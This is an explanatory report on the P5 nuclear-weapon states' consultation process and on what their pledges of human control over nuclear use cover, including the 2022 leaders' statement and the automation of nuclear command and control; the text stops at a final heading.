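# Human control of nuclear use in the P5 process among China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States

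## What is the P5 process, and what does human control of nuclear use mean?

The P5 process is a forum in which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States consult each other about their nuclear weapons and their duties under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Officials of the five governments have met, with gaps, since 2009. They meet in private and publish little. In recent years each government has declared, in its own words, that humans control its nuclear weapons. This issue has become more pressing as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The five have never publicly made that declaration together.

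### The treaty and its five nuclear-weapon states

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). That count includes North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains in legal dispute. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only the P5 qualify. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons. In exchange, these states get access to the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a promise, in Article VI, that the parties will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm. Article VI sets no deadline, and the parties argue over how far the five have honoured it at review conferences, normally held every five years. In *The Potential of the P5 Process*, Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, accuses all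 five of ignoring this duty.

The five states are called the "P5" because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Countryman prefers "N5", to distinguish their role as nuclear powers from their role on the Council. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but take no part in the process, so an agreement among the five would not cover their arsenals.

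### How the meetings began

The P5 process began as a British idea. On 5 February 2008 Des Browne, then defence secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, that Britain would host a technical conference for the five states' nuclear laboratories on verification, meaning how one state can check that another has dismantled a warhead. Browne hoped that working together on a hard technical problem would build trust and make further cuts easier. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) recounts that the 2005 review conference had ended without an agreed final document, and that the five wanted to avoid a second failure in 2010 by showing the other parties that they took their obligations seriously.

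By the London conference on 3–4 September 2009, the plan had widened, and most delegates were policy officials. Their joint statement, reproduced in King's College London's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), lists verification, strategic stability and the response to nuclear accidents. The five states also considered sharing definitions of nuclear terms and information about their doctrines (their policies on when and why they might use nuclear weapons). They noted that Article VI binds every party to the treaty, not just themselves.

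Regular meetings followed the London one only after the 2010 review conference, starting in Paris in mid-2011. This is probably why some accounts, including Countryman's, date the process from 2010.

### How the forum works

The five states take turns chairing the process for about a year each. Britain took over in September 2025 and handed over to France in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026). The chair, called the "coordinator" in some documents, calls the meetings and proposes what to discuss, but it cannot make anyone attend. It can also mediate. The European Leadership Network's *The P5 Process* recounts that Britain saw itself as a neutral bridge-builder between the larger nuclear powers when it held the chair in 2019–20. The chair can hold meetings outside its own country, as Russia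 did in Riyadh and China did in Dubai in 2024.

The five states meet at several levels. Undersecretaries or deputy foreign ministers attend formal conferences and "principals' meetings", the latter often held alongside NPT or UN gatherings. Ambassadors in Geneva and Vienna have met between these sessions. Expert groups cover particular subjects, including the doctrine exchange, in which the five present their nuclear doctrines to one another and ask questions. Heads of state have never met in this format, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, senior officials have mostly stayed away. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that the usual participants were two bureaucratic levels lower than before, though some of them found the talks at that level more substantive.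 Officials of that rank can explain policy but have little power to change it.

The process has no charter or written procedure, and the officials who run it want to keep it that way. One told Hoell and Persbo that it is "inherently informal". Another warned that the five might never repeat their first formal workplan, which they adopted in Beijing in 2019. The five decide everything by consensus, so a single state can hold up a joint text or a meeting's date, venue, agenda or attendees' rank. Countryman argues that such disputes have long given governments an excuse for meeting less.

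Delegates also have no mandate to negotiate treaties. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls the process "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body". On strategic risk reduction, which means making nuclear use through war, miscalculation, accident or misunderstanding less likely, he finds that governments have not authorised their officials to do more than describe the risks. The United States has lately called for arms-control talks among all five states, but Shah thinks that adding such talks to the P5 process would damage the modest work it can do. The process could still produce a joint statement, because that needs the approval of the five governments but creates no legal obligation.

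The five states decided in 2009 to write a common glossary of nuclear terms so that their officials would stop misunderstanding one another. They set up a working group under Chinese leadership in 2011 and presented the first edition in 2015. Critics complained that it borrowed many of its definitions from existing glossaries. An official from one of the five replied that this missed the point, since all five had now accepted definitions that some of them had worked out in earlier negotiations. Both may be right. The glossary took about six years even though some of its definitions already existed, so agreement on a phrase as unsettled as "human control" may also come slowly.

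Outsiders get only partial information about these meetings. The five issued joint statements regularly until 2016 and agreed on their last one in January 2022. Since then, most news has come from short notices by whichever country is chairing. Russia's notice on the Riyadh meeting gave the date, place and participants, but not what they discussed. The latest known meeting, in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, became public because diplomats spoke anonymously to the Arms Control Association's magazine. By the magazine's November issue, none of the five governments had described what was discussed. Berger, in *Great Expectations*, had already called the process "largely opaque" in its first years, and Browne himself later called it a cartel. Its defenders answer that officials speak more frankly in private, and that the five do brief groups of non-nuclear states that ask. The five may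 have discussed human control without any government reporting it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that they did not.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. Automation means that a machine does part of this work without a person doing it at the time. There are two kinds of automation, and they behave very differently.

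With rule-based automation, engineers write down in advance what the machine should do, such as sound an alarm when a heat signal passes a set level. The same input always gives the same result, and an inspector can read the rule. The system fails when something happens that its designers did not foresee. With machine learning, engineers supply a large number of examples and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them correctly. Nobody writes the rule, and often nobody can state it afterwards. Such programs work far better on messy material like photographs or speech, but they can go badly wrong on cases unlike their examples. This limitation matters for nuclear war because no one has ever recorded a large missile attack, so developers would have to train the programs on tests, exercises and simulations.

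In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) see possible uses for AI in early warning and intelligence, in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and in delivery systems, but note that experts still debate how much AI armed forces will adopt. To show what a promise of human control would cover, this section divides a nuclear decision into six steps: detection, assessment, advice, decision, transmission and launch. The steps overlap in practice, and states arrange them differently.

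To detect missile launches, satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines and radars follow objects in flight. For decades, rule-based software has done a first sort of these signals, raising an alarm when they cross set thresholds. Machine learning could pick out fainter or more unusual signs, such as a change in the movements of mobile missile launchers days before any launch.

**Assessment.** Officers then have to work out whether the alarm is real, who fired, and where the missiles will land. Rule-based programs calculate trajectories from radar tracks. A machine-learning system could combine satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages into a single estimate of the likelihood of an attack. The classic example of why a person should stay involved at this stage is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning computers reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer,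 Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false and reported it as false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. The error came from a conventional system, without machine learning, in conditions its designers had not allowed for.

**Advice.** Military staff present the leader with options. Ordinary software can pull up prepared plans and calculate how long each would take. Machine learning could also rank the options, predict how the adversary would respond, or draft the briefing. Shah's worry applies most strongly at this stage. He writes that AI already processes intelligence and supports decisions in military operations, in ways that shorten the time for choosing in a crisis and weaken confidence in the information. Faster analysis could in principle give the leader more time to decide, but that benefit disappears if both sides use the saved time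 to act sooner.

In the decision step, a leader or small group chooses whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone has that authority. A rule-based system in their place would follow a standing instruction to launch once certain conditions hold, while a machine-learning system would weigh the evidence and choose. People usually mean this step when they speak of "AI launching nuclear weapons". The five states' declarations most plainly rule out a machine making this choice.

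**Transmission.** The order travels in code over several channels, and the receivers check that it is genuine. Machines have long handled the encryption and routing, and machine learning could find a path through damaged networks or spot a forged message. A "dead hand" arrangement, which can follow fixed rules without any AI, sends the order automatically if sensors register nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership is lost. The Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s came close to this, although former Soviet officers have described a crew in a bunker who kept the final say.

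**Launch.** Crews carry out the order, normally with at least two people acting together. Nobody can call a ballistic missile back after launch. It steers itself using rule-based guidance, a kind of automation that no government proposes to give up. Machine learning would matter more for uncrewed craft carrying nuclear weapons, which might choose their own routes. They might also choose their own targets, but every version of the human-control principle should exclude such a design.

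### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control refers to a "loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from the US Defense Department, which in 2012 described a human as "in the loop" when weapons systems "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human "on the loop" supervises a system that chooses and attacks targets by itself, and can step in to stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", the system acts and no person can intervene.

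With a person in the loop, a missile crew can do nothing until it has received and checked an order from the leader. If the person is only on the loop, a machine would start the launch sequence and an officer could cancel it. If confusion or a broken telephone line kept anyone from acting, there would be no launch under the first arrangement, but the launch would go ahead under the second. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less, so the officer might have very little time to cancel the launch.

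The 2012 wording concerns a weapon and its targets, so it covers who must approve an attack but not where that person's information comes from. A president who authorises a strike because a machine-learning system wrongly reported incoming missiles is still in the loop by this definition, and so is an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen. Being in the loop is therefore a minimum standard, and two governments could both claim to meet it while running quite different systems.

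### What a promise covers

The wording of a pledge therefore determines how much of the chain it covers. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read literally, this covers one of the six steps. It rules out letting a machine choose nuclear war, and presumably also a dead hand, in which a rule in effect replaces the leader's decision. It does not require a person like Petrov at the assessment step, or anyone at all between the satellite and the leader's briefing.

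France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used broader language in August 2022, in a joint working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers detection, assessment and advice, while "executing" covers transmission and launch. The three states seem to take for granted that a human makes the decision itself. Su and colleagues connect this commitment with another in the same paper, on procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. The second commitment does not mention AI, but it addresses a danger that the first leaves open, since a person can be involved at every step and still have no time to think.

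The broader wording also has weaknesses. It covers only "critical" actions, and the three governments did not say which those are. "Involvement" could mean an analyst who checks every alarm, or one who glances at a summary. The wording does not ban AI from any part of the chain, so a machine-learning program may screen satellite data as long as people stay involved. The narrower promise has the advantage that everyone knows roughly what it means. According to the Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

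Neither version addresses the danger from AI in conventional weapons. Su and colleagues point out that AI could guide long-range missiles more precisely and track the mobile launchers that some states rely on to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces this way might use them early in a crisis. This would break neither promise, because humans would make the decision using information that humans had checked.

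## What did the five leaders say in January 2022, and what did they leave out?

The last text that all five states have publicly agreed on is a statement their leaders issued on 3 January 2022, which the UK government published in full as *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*. In about 300 words, the leaders affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won, described what nuclear weapons are for, repeated some of their NPT obligations, declared that none of their nuclear weapons is targeted at any country, and promised to guard against unauthorised or unintended use. They did not mention AI, automation or the people who would decide on nuclear use. No other public text from all five leaders comes as close to the subject, so any implied promise of human control would have to be in this one.

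### A sentence from Geneva

The most quoted sentence in the statement, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", comes from the first summit between US president Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, held in Geneva in November 1985. Neither side had drafted a final statement beforehand, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Gorbachev wanted Reagan to honour SALT II, an arms-limitation treaty that Washington had never ratified, and to return to a strict reading of the treaty on missile defences, which would have ruled out Reagan's planned space-based shield. He got neither, but the two sides agreed on the sentence and pledged not to seek military superiority.

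In the communiqué (Reagan Library, 1985), the two leaders also stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, "whether nuclear or conventional". They agreed to speed up arms negotiations already under way, including on halving both nuclear arsenals. They used the sentence again after their Washington summit of December 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, 1987), where they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. The European Leadership Network's *Impact case study* credits the sentence with helping to make such agreements possible. It may have helped, but the negotiations had started before the sentence existed, and both leaders wanted a deal. In 2022, the five leaders had no five-way arms talks for the sentence to help.

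US president Joe Biden and Russian president Vladimir Putin revived the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Dozens of experts and former officials had urged them to, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*. Their three-paragraph *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021) also includes a plan for regular US-Russian talks, which the two presidents hoped would prepare the ground for future arms control.

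Putin and Xi Jinping followed on 28 June with a statement that nuclear war "has no winners and should never be unleashed", a looser wording, at least in English. In *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, a commentary printed with the leaders' text, Gittings (2022) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry had left this passage out of its summary. Three of the five leaders had now endorsed the idea in pairs, but according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, all five had never affirmed it at the same time.

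### How the five agreed

For years, China had wanted all five states to affirm the sentence together, and Russia said it had asked Donald Trump in 2018 to reaffirm it jointly with Putin. *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War* (Bugos and Masterson, 2022) reports that the United States resisted a Chinese proposal for a joint declaration when the five met in 2020. After Biden endorsed the sentence, only Britain and France were still holding out.

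British and French diplomats gave the European Leadership Network two explanations that seem to contradict each other. Some said the sentence was self-evident and did not need saying, while others said it would constrain nuclear policy. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2022), a progressive American news site, attributes to both governments the fear that the pledge would weaken deterrence. Deterrence requires a would-be attacker to believe that London or Paris might really fire, and a public vow never to fight a nuclear war could weaken that belief. A network commentary that Gittings quotes helps to reconcile the two explanations. Some officials worried that the sentence would bring pressure for policy changes they did not want, a worry they could have even if they thought the sentence itself changed nothing.

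France chaired the P5 process while the five states were preparing the leaders' statement. Delegates met in Paris on 2–3 December 2021, their first meeting in person for nearly two years, and on 7 December the five submitted a working paper on strategic risk reduction to the upcoming NPT review conference. France (2022) later presented the Paris meeting and the leaders' statement together to the Conference on Disarmament, and read the statement aloud. Members of the European Leadership Network had also written privately to President Emmanuel Macron that December. The network's director, Adam Thomson, believes this lobbying had "a real impact" on French decision-makers, though his view should be discounted somewhat because he is judging his own campaign.

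Gittings suspects another motive. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it, came into force in January 2021. The five had jointly condemned that treaty in 2018, and he thinks they wanted something to counter its appeal. The timing fits, but he offers this as a suggestion and cites nobody who took part in the talks.

The participants have said little, and much of it concerns who deserves the credit. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said in TASS's *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia* that the text was a Russian initiative. The five had planned to release it when the review conference was due to open in New York on 4 January, and they published it anyway after the pandemic forced another postponement. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov, quoted in TASS's *Joint statement of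 nuclear powers' leaders negotiated via diplomatic channels*, added only that diplomats had negotiated the text and that it fully reflected each leader's position.

Chinese officials also claimed a leading part. Pekingnology's *Joint statement from five nuclear-weapon states on preventing nuclear war* (2022) translated an interview in which vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said that China had long promoted the central sentence and had also pressed for the clause on targeting. The Russian and Chinese accounts can both be true if Moscow proposed a joint text and Beijing added to it. None of these accounts describes earlier drafts or unsuccessful proposals, so they do not show whether anyone proposed a line on human control.

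### What the other clauses add

The statement opens with the five leaders calling the avoidance of war between nuclear-weapon states, and the reduction of strategic risks, their "foremost responsibilities". Zakharova concluded from this that any war between nuclear-armed states, nuclear or conventional, is inadmissible. The leaders' wording is weaker, because "nuclear-weapon states" covers only the five, not every state with nuclear arms, and a responsibility to avoid war is not a ban on it. The idea goes back to the 1985 communiqué, but there Reagan and Gorbachev spoke only for their own two countries. They also promised not to seek military superiority, which the five leaders did not do.

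The leaders also said that, as long as nuclear weapons exist, they "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". This sentence appears next to the Geneva sentence but drew much less attention. *Letter dated 1 May 2000* (de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues, 2000), the long joint statement that the five ambassadors sent to the president of the 2000 review conference, does not describe what the weapons are for. The 2022 statement therefore added a common purpose, but this demanded little because each government already described its own arsenal as defensive. The clause does not rule out using nuclear weapons first, since a state losing a conventional war could fire first and call it self-defence.

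China, whose policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, wanted the five to go further. The day after the statement, Fu Cong, who headed the foreign ministry's arms-control department, said he hoped the other four would make the same commitment, according to CGTN's *China hopes P5 commits to mutual no first use of nuclear weapons* (2022).

The NPT passage mostly repeats old commitments. The leaders quoted Article VI, which has bound their states since they joined the treaty, and called for the preservation of existing arms-control agreements. Gittings found a small improvement on a text that the five foreign ministers had issued in March 2020. The ministers had committed themselves to good-faith talks on disarmament but dropped the treaty's words about ending the arms race "at an early date", and the leaders restored them. The passage is still less specific than the 2000 statement. The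 leaders named no agreement except the NPT, whereas the ambassadors in 2000 had backed the treaty banning nuclear tests, called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and looked forward to a third round of US-Russian arms cuts.

The leaders' statement on de-targeting repeated an earlier one, as they acknowledged by reiterating "the validity of our previous statements". In 2000 the ambassadors had declared that none of their weapons were targeted at any state. The difference in 2022 was that the leaders themselves declared it, as Fu Cong emphasized. A de-targeted missile's guidance computer holds either no target coordinates or those of a point in the open ocean, so a missile launched by accident would probably not hit a city. But crews can reload real coordinates within minutes, and outsiders cannot check whether they have.

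In the closing paragraph, the leaders promised to seek diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation and prevent an arms race, and to respect each other's "security interests and concerns". Zakharova specifically praised that last phrase. Russia was then demanding security guarantees from the United States and NATO, and talks were due the following week.

### Does the clause on unauthorised use imply human control?

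In the clause closest to the question of human control, each leader promises to keep up and improve their country's own measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. The 2000 statement has no similar clause, but most of the five had already made such a commitment. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and France and Britain made similar agreements with Moscow later that decade. China was not party to any of these agreements, so the clause probably added most to its commitments.

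The clause on unauthorised use gives some support for reading human control into the statement. If a use can be unauthorised, somebody must have the right to authorise it. The clause would clearly cover a missile launched because of a software fault or a hacker's forged order, and a launch by an officer acting without orders. It would also cover a machine-learning system that fired when nobody had given it the power to do so.

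The reading fails if a government hands over that power on purpose. A leader who fears a surprise attack could switch on a fully automatic "dead hand" that launches missiles when the attack comes. The leader would have authorised that launch in advance and the state would have intended it, so the clause does not forbid the arrangement, even though no person would have made the decision at the time.

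A false alarm in the same system is a harder case. If the sensors mistook an earthquake for a nuclear explosion, the state would not have wanted the resulting launch, so "unintended" seems a fair word for it. The clause would then oblige the government, in a loose political sense, to reduce the chance of such an error, but the government could do that by buying better sensors, without putting a person back into the chain.

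The words also fit badly when a leader orders a strike on bad information, such as a false warning, because the leader has still authorised and intended it. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, seem to have had this gap in mind, or at least their wording covers it. Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Nunn, a former senator, lead the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. They welcomed the leaders' statement and asked for safeguards against "unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use", though the leaders had not included "mistaken".

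Some of the best-known measures against unauthorised use are automatic. The United States fits weapons with coded locks so that a crew, or a thief, cannot arm them without a code from higher up. These locks work by taking a choice away from the people handling the weapon. The clause is about keeping control with authorised people, and it leaves each government free to use more or less automation to do that.

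Later events also count a little against the broader reading. Seven months after the statement, France, Britain and the United States included a separate commitment to human control in their joint working paper, and Biden and Xi issued another in 2024. They would have had less reason to do so if the January clause had already settled the matter. This is only modest evidence, because governments often repeat themselves in this field, as they did in the January statement.

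On 4 January Fu Cong told reporters that the five should hold in-depth talks on missile defence, outer space, cyberspace and AI (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry*, 2022). Three days later the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (2022), whose leaders include Browne, Moniz, Nunn and the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, called the Geneva principle especially important because new technologies were leaving leaders less time to decide. The European Leadership Network hoped that a future working group of the five would study how emerging technologies might cause a crisis to escalate. The only phrase in the five leaders' statement that could cover any of these subjects is "strategic risks", which they did not define.

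### How people received it

Most officials and arms-control groups welcomed the statement, and many also made requests. In the *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2022), UN Secretary-General António Guterres looked forward to details of future initiatives and repeated that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the risk. Germany's foreign ministry wanted concrete steps towards disarmament.

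Beatrice Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, saw hypocrisy in the pledge, writing that the five were "doing exactly the opposite in reality" by spending billions on modernising their arsenals and standing ready to start a nuclear war. Knox (2022) found the pledge ominous because tension over Ukraine was rising. She saw it as a reminder of what could happen without diplomacy to back it up, in *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

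Gittings argued that if a nuclear war must never be fought, the threat behind deterrence is either a bluff, which someone may call, or a sincere threat to do what the leaders have just said must never happen. Defenders of deterrence would answer that the threat exists so that nobody ever has to carry it out, and the clause about preventing war roughly reflects that position. The two sides disagree about whether a threat can stay believable after the state making it has publicly ruled out the war it would lead to. British and French officials, who support deterrence, had evidently worried about the same thing.

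Before the war began, commentators in Moscow and Kyiv tied the statement to the quarrel over Ukraine. The PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), from a Russian think tank, called the passage on diplomacy especially relevant to Russia's talks with the United States and NATO, due to start on 10 January. Ukrinform's *Putin walking back on own ultimatum snubbed in the West*, from Ukraine's national news agency, described the statement as a Russian attempt to save face after Washington rejected Moscow's demands.

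### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven weeks after the statement. That morning Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never known in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert. Lozier (2022), in *Ukraine*, writes that Putin repeatedly raised the threat of nuclear use. Lozier, a retired French vice-admiral who once headed the nuclear forces division of the armed forces staff, calls the Russian approach "aggressive sanctuarisation", in which a state uses its nuclear weapons to keep others away while it attacks a neighbour.

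Whether Russia broke the statement depends on the clause. Russia can claim to have kept to the literal wording of the two most prominent passages, because its invasion of Ukraine was not a war between nuclear-weapon states and nobody has fought a nuclear war. It has a much weaker case on the purpose of nuclear weapons, because threats that protect an invasion are difficult to describe as deterring aggression. Its record is probably worst on the promise to comply with non-proliferation commitments. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine joined the NPT and gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil.

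In November 2022, Russia's foreign ministry said it "fully" reaffirmed its commitment to the January statement, as The Jerusalem Post reported, and called avoiding a clash between nuclear powers its first priority. This fits Zakharova's original reading. If the statement mainly means that nuclear powers must not fight one another, Moscow can use it to warn NATO to stay out of Ukraine. Western governments could cite the same 300-word statement against Putin's threats.

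Supporters of the statement can still argue that a shared sentence gives people something to judge threats by. A critic of Putin's warnings can now quote a position he took jointly with the other four leaders. Before January 2022, the critic would have had to quote his bilateral texts with Biden and Xi, or else quote Reagan and Gorbachev. Gittings noted that January that any interviewer could now ask a defence secretary or foreign minister how the sentence is consistent with being prepared to use nuclear weapons. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the PIR Center, defended the statement more modestly, remarking that it is a banality when the five say nuclear war is bad, but that it is time to start worrying when they cannot even say that.

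Russia's reaffirmation is some evidence for this view, since a government that thought the sentence worthless could have ignored it. But Moscow gave up nothing by repeating the sentence, and Putin had gone on making threats after he first agreed to it. The sentence still mattered enough to be used again at Shenzhen in November 2026, but at most it exposed leaders who made such threats to slightly more criticism. It can do even that only because threats are public. A state that quietly let a machine take over part of its launch procedure would attract no such criticism, whatever its leaders had promised.

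## How do the five discuss doctrine and risk, and has automation come up?

The five have discussed nuclear doctrine on and off since their first conference in 2009, and they have also worked on strategic risk reduction since 2019. AI could easily come up under either subject, since software that reads warning data or shortens a leader's time to decide affects how a state would use its weapons and how it might use them by mistake. But King's College London has collected the joint statement or chair's summary from all ten formal conferences, along with later notices by the chairs, and none of these texts mentions AI, automation, new technologies or human control. How much this omission means depends on what the five usually put into such texts and what they do in the meetings.

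### Doctrine, reports and a glossary, 2009–2016

The five said little about doctrine in their early statements. After the 2011 Paris conference they gave it part of one sentence, and wrote more about verification and how to respond if a state leaves the NPT. They did not use the word in their statements after the 2012 Washington and 2013 Geneva conferences. In Geneva, however, they did assess strategic stability, which roughly means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first.

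Some hosts also showed the other delegations their facilities. In Washington, American officials described their work at the Nevada National Security Site, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, and gave a tour of the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Staff there exchange notices with other governments under arms-control agreements, for example about missile launches. In 2014 China took its visitors to its data centre for detecting nuclear tests. The Washington tour is the closest the five come, in these texts, to seeing each other's nuclear communications, but the Risk Reduction Center handles messages between governments. Warnings of attack and launch orders travel through other systems.

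The five also had to agree on how to report to other states, because the 2010 review conference's action plan called on them to account for their progress on disarmament. They discussed a standard reporting form in Washington, gave France the lead on it, and announced in Beijing in April 2014 that they had agreed on a common framework. Britain later dated the agreement to 2013. In Beijing they also introduced their national reports to one another before taking them to that year's preparatory meeting for the next review conference.

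The framework has not settled the argument about transparency. *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of several governments. In the Irish chapter, Ciarán Doyle asks for reports that other states can compare and then discuss with each nuclear power, a demand he calls modest. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the five removed even mild requests for transparency and accountability from the draft that the review conference was negotiating that spring. National reports are useful for human control because each government writes its own and can describe its safeguards without clearing the words with the other four, as it would have to do in a communiqué.

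The Chinese-led working group on the glossary set its milestones at an experts' meeting in September 2013 and met them with the first edition in 2015. The five decided in September 2016 to continue the work. By August 2021 France, then the chair, was describing the second edition as almost ready for print, and the five endorsed it that December. The conference texts trace this progress but don't list the terms under discussion, so they don't show whether anyone proposed to define automation.

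From 2014, the five discussed doctrine regularly. In Beijing that year, each government presented its perspective on its own doctrine and on international security, with the stated aim of building "strategic trust". They discussed doctrine again in London in February 2015 and in Washington in September 2016. After both of these later conferences, they wrote that further disarmament would have to consider "all factors that could affect global strategic stability". Diplomats usually use this phrase to refer to missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. It is broad enough to include AI, but the five did not name any factors.

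### Strategic risk reduction, 2019–2021

France had offered to host the next conference in 2017, but the five did not hold another formal one until 30 January 2019, in Beijing. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament a few days later that the five had agreed to assess each other's strategic intentions objectively, to talk more about doctrine, and to do their utmost to prevent nuclear risks, especially those arising from "miscalculation and misperception". In earlier texts, the five had presented doctrine talks mainly as a way to build trust and prepare for disarmament, but in Beijing they also connected them with preventing an unintended war.

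The Beijing conference also set five areas of work, which Britain listed after it hosted the London conference of 12–13 February 2020:

- doctrine and policy, together with strategic risk reduction
- the second phase of the glossary
- a protocol to the treaty that keeps Southeast Asia free of nuclear weapons
- a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons
- the peaceful uses of nuclear technology

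Automation in NC3 could only really belong in the first area. In London the five agreed that their experts should keep meeting on doctrine after the coming review conference and should "deepen their dialogue" on risk. They also planned a side event at that conference to present their doctrines to the other parties. The pandemic then postponed the conference and most of what they had prepared.

Senior officials met online on 8 July 2021 under the French chair. France reported afterwards that the five considered strategic risk reduction increasingly important and were ready to work on it for the long term. By the Paris conference of 2–3 December 2021, risk reduction had become a separate workstream. The five acknowledged a responsibility to work together to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict and promised to build on their risk reduction work over the next review cycle. Four days later they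 submitted their joint working paper on the subject.

The Paris communiqué also describes the doctrine exchange itself as "a tangible risk reduction measure". If officials know when another state says it might use nuclear weapons, they are less likely to cross that threshold by accident or to mistake a routine exercise for preparations to attack. This works only if the officials believe what they hear and what they learn reaches the people who would make decisions in a crisis. The communiqué addresses neither condition, and critics of the exchanges have focused on the first.

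### Meetings since the invasion of Ukraine

After February 2022, the three Western states took what Sahil Shah, writing for the European Leadership Network, describes as a "no business as usual" approach to Russia, though some applied it more strictly than others. The five kept meeting, and Shah credits them with continuing their work on both doctrine and risk. But they no longer wrote joint accounts, so the record of these years depends on the chairs' notices.

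Russia chaired the process in 2023 and 2024. It announced a working-level meeting in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and another in Geneva on 23 July 2024, held alongside a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference. Russia described the Geneva meeting as the last in a series of activities under its chair, and did not report what the delegates discussed at either meeting. King's College London's collection includes no joint text or chair's notice from the two years between the leaders' statement and the Riyadh meeting, but the five may have met in that time.

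After taking over as coordinator, China convened experts in Dubai on 4 December 2024. According to its notice, the five had a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines" and agreed that the discussion was timely because it would help them understand each other's doctrines and avoid miscalculation. About two weeks earlier, Putin had approved a revised Russian doctrine that loosened the stated conditions for nuclear use, which may be why the delegates considered the discussion timely. China did not report whether anyone asked the Russian delegation about the changes.

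Britain chaired the process from September 2025. Its national report to the 2026 review conference listed two meetings so far, the latest in December 2025, and gave their subjects as doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and "practical steps that could reduce risk". Britain had also supported the Young Professionals Network, a group of younger academics and civil-society experts from the five countries that began as a pilot project after the Paris conference. Shah thinks Britain was cautious about widening the agenda or raising the rank of participants, partly because of Russia and partly because relations with Washington had become turbulent.

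The five traditionally issue a joint statement before a review conference, and Shah wrote in April 2026 that people expected them to attempt one again. They have not publicly agreed on one since January 2022. The review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Chatham House attributes this mainly to a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process. France took the chair in September 2026, and the five met in New York in early October.

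Chatham House writes that dialogue among the five "has stalled in recent years", which seems to conflict with Shah's judgment that the workstreams are still active. The two probably differ on what counts as dialogue. The five have met at least once a year since 2024, but the only published result of these meetings is the agreement in Dubai that the discussion was worth having.

### Inside a doctrine exchange

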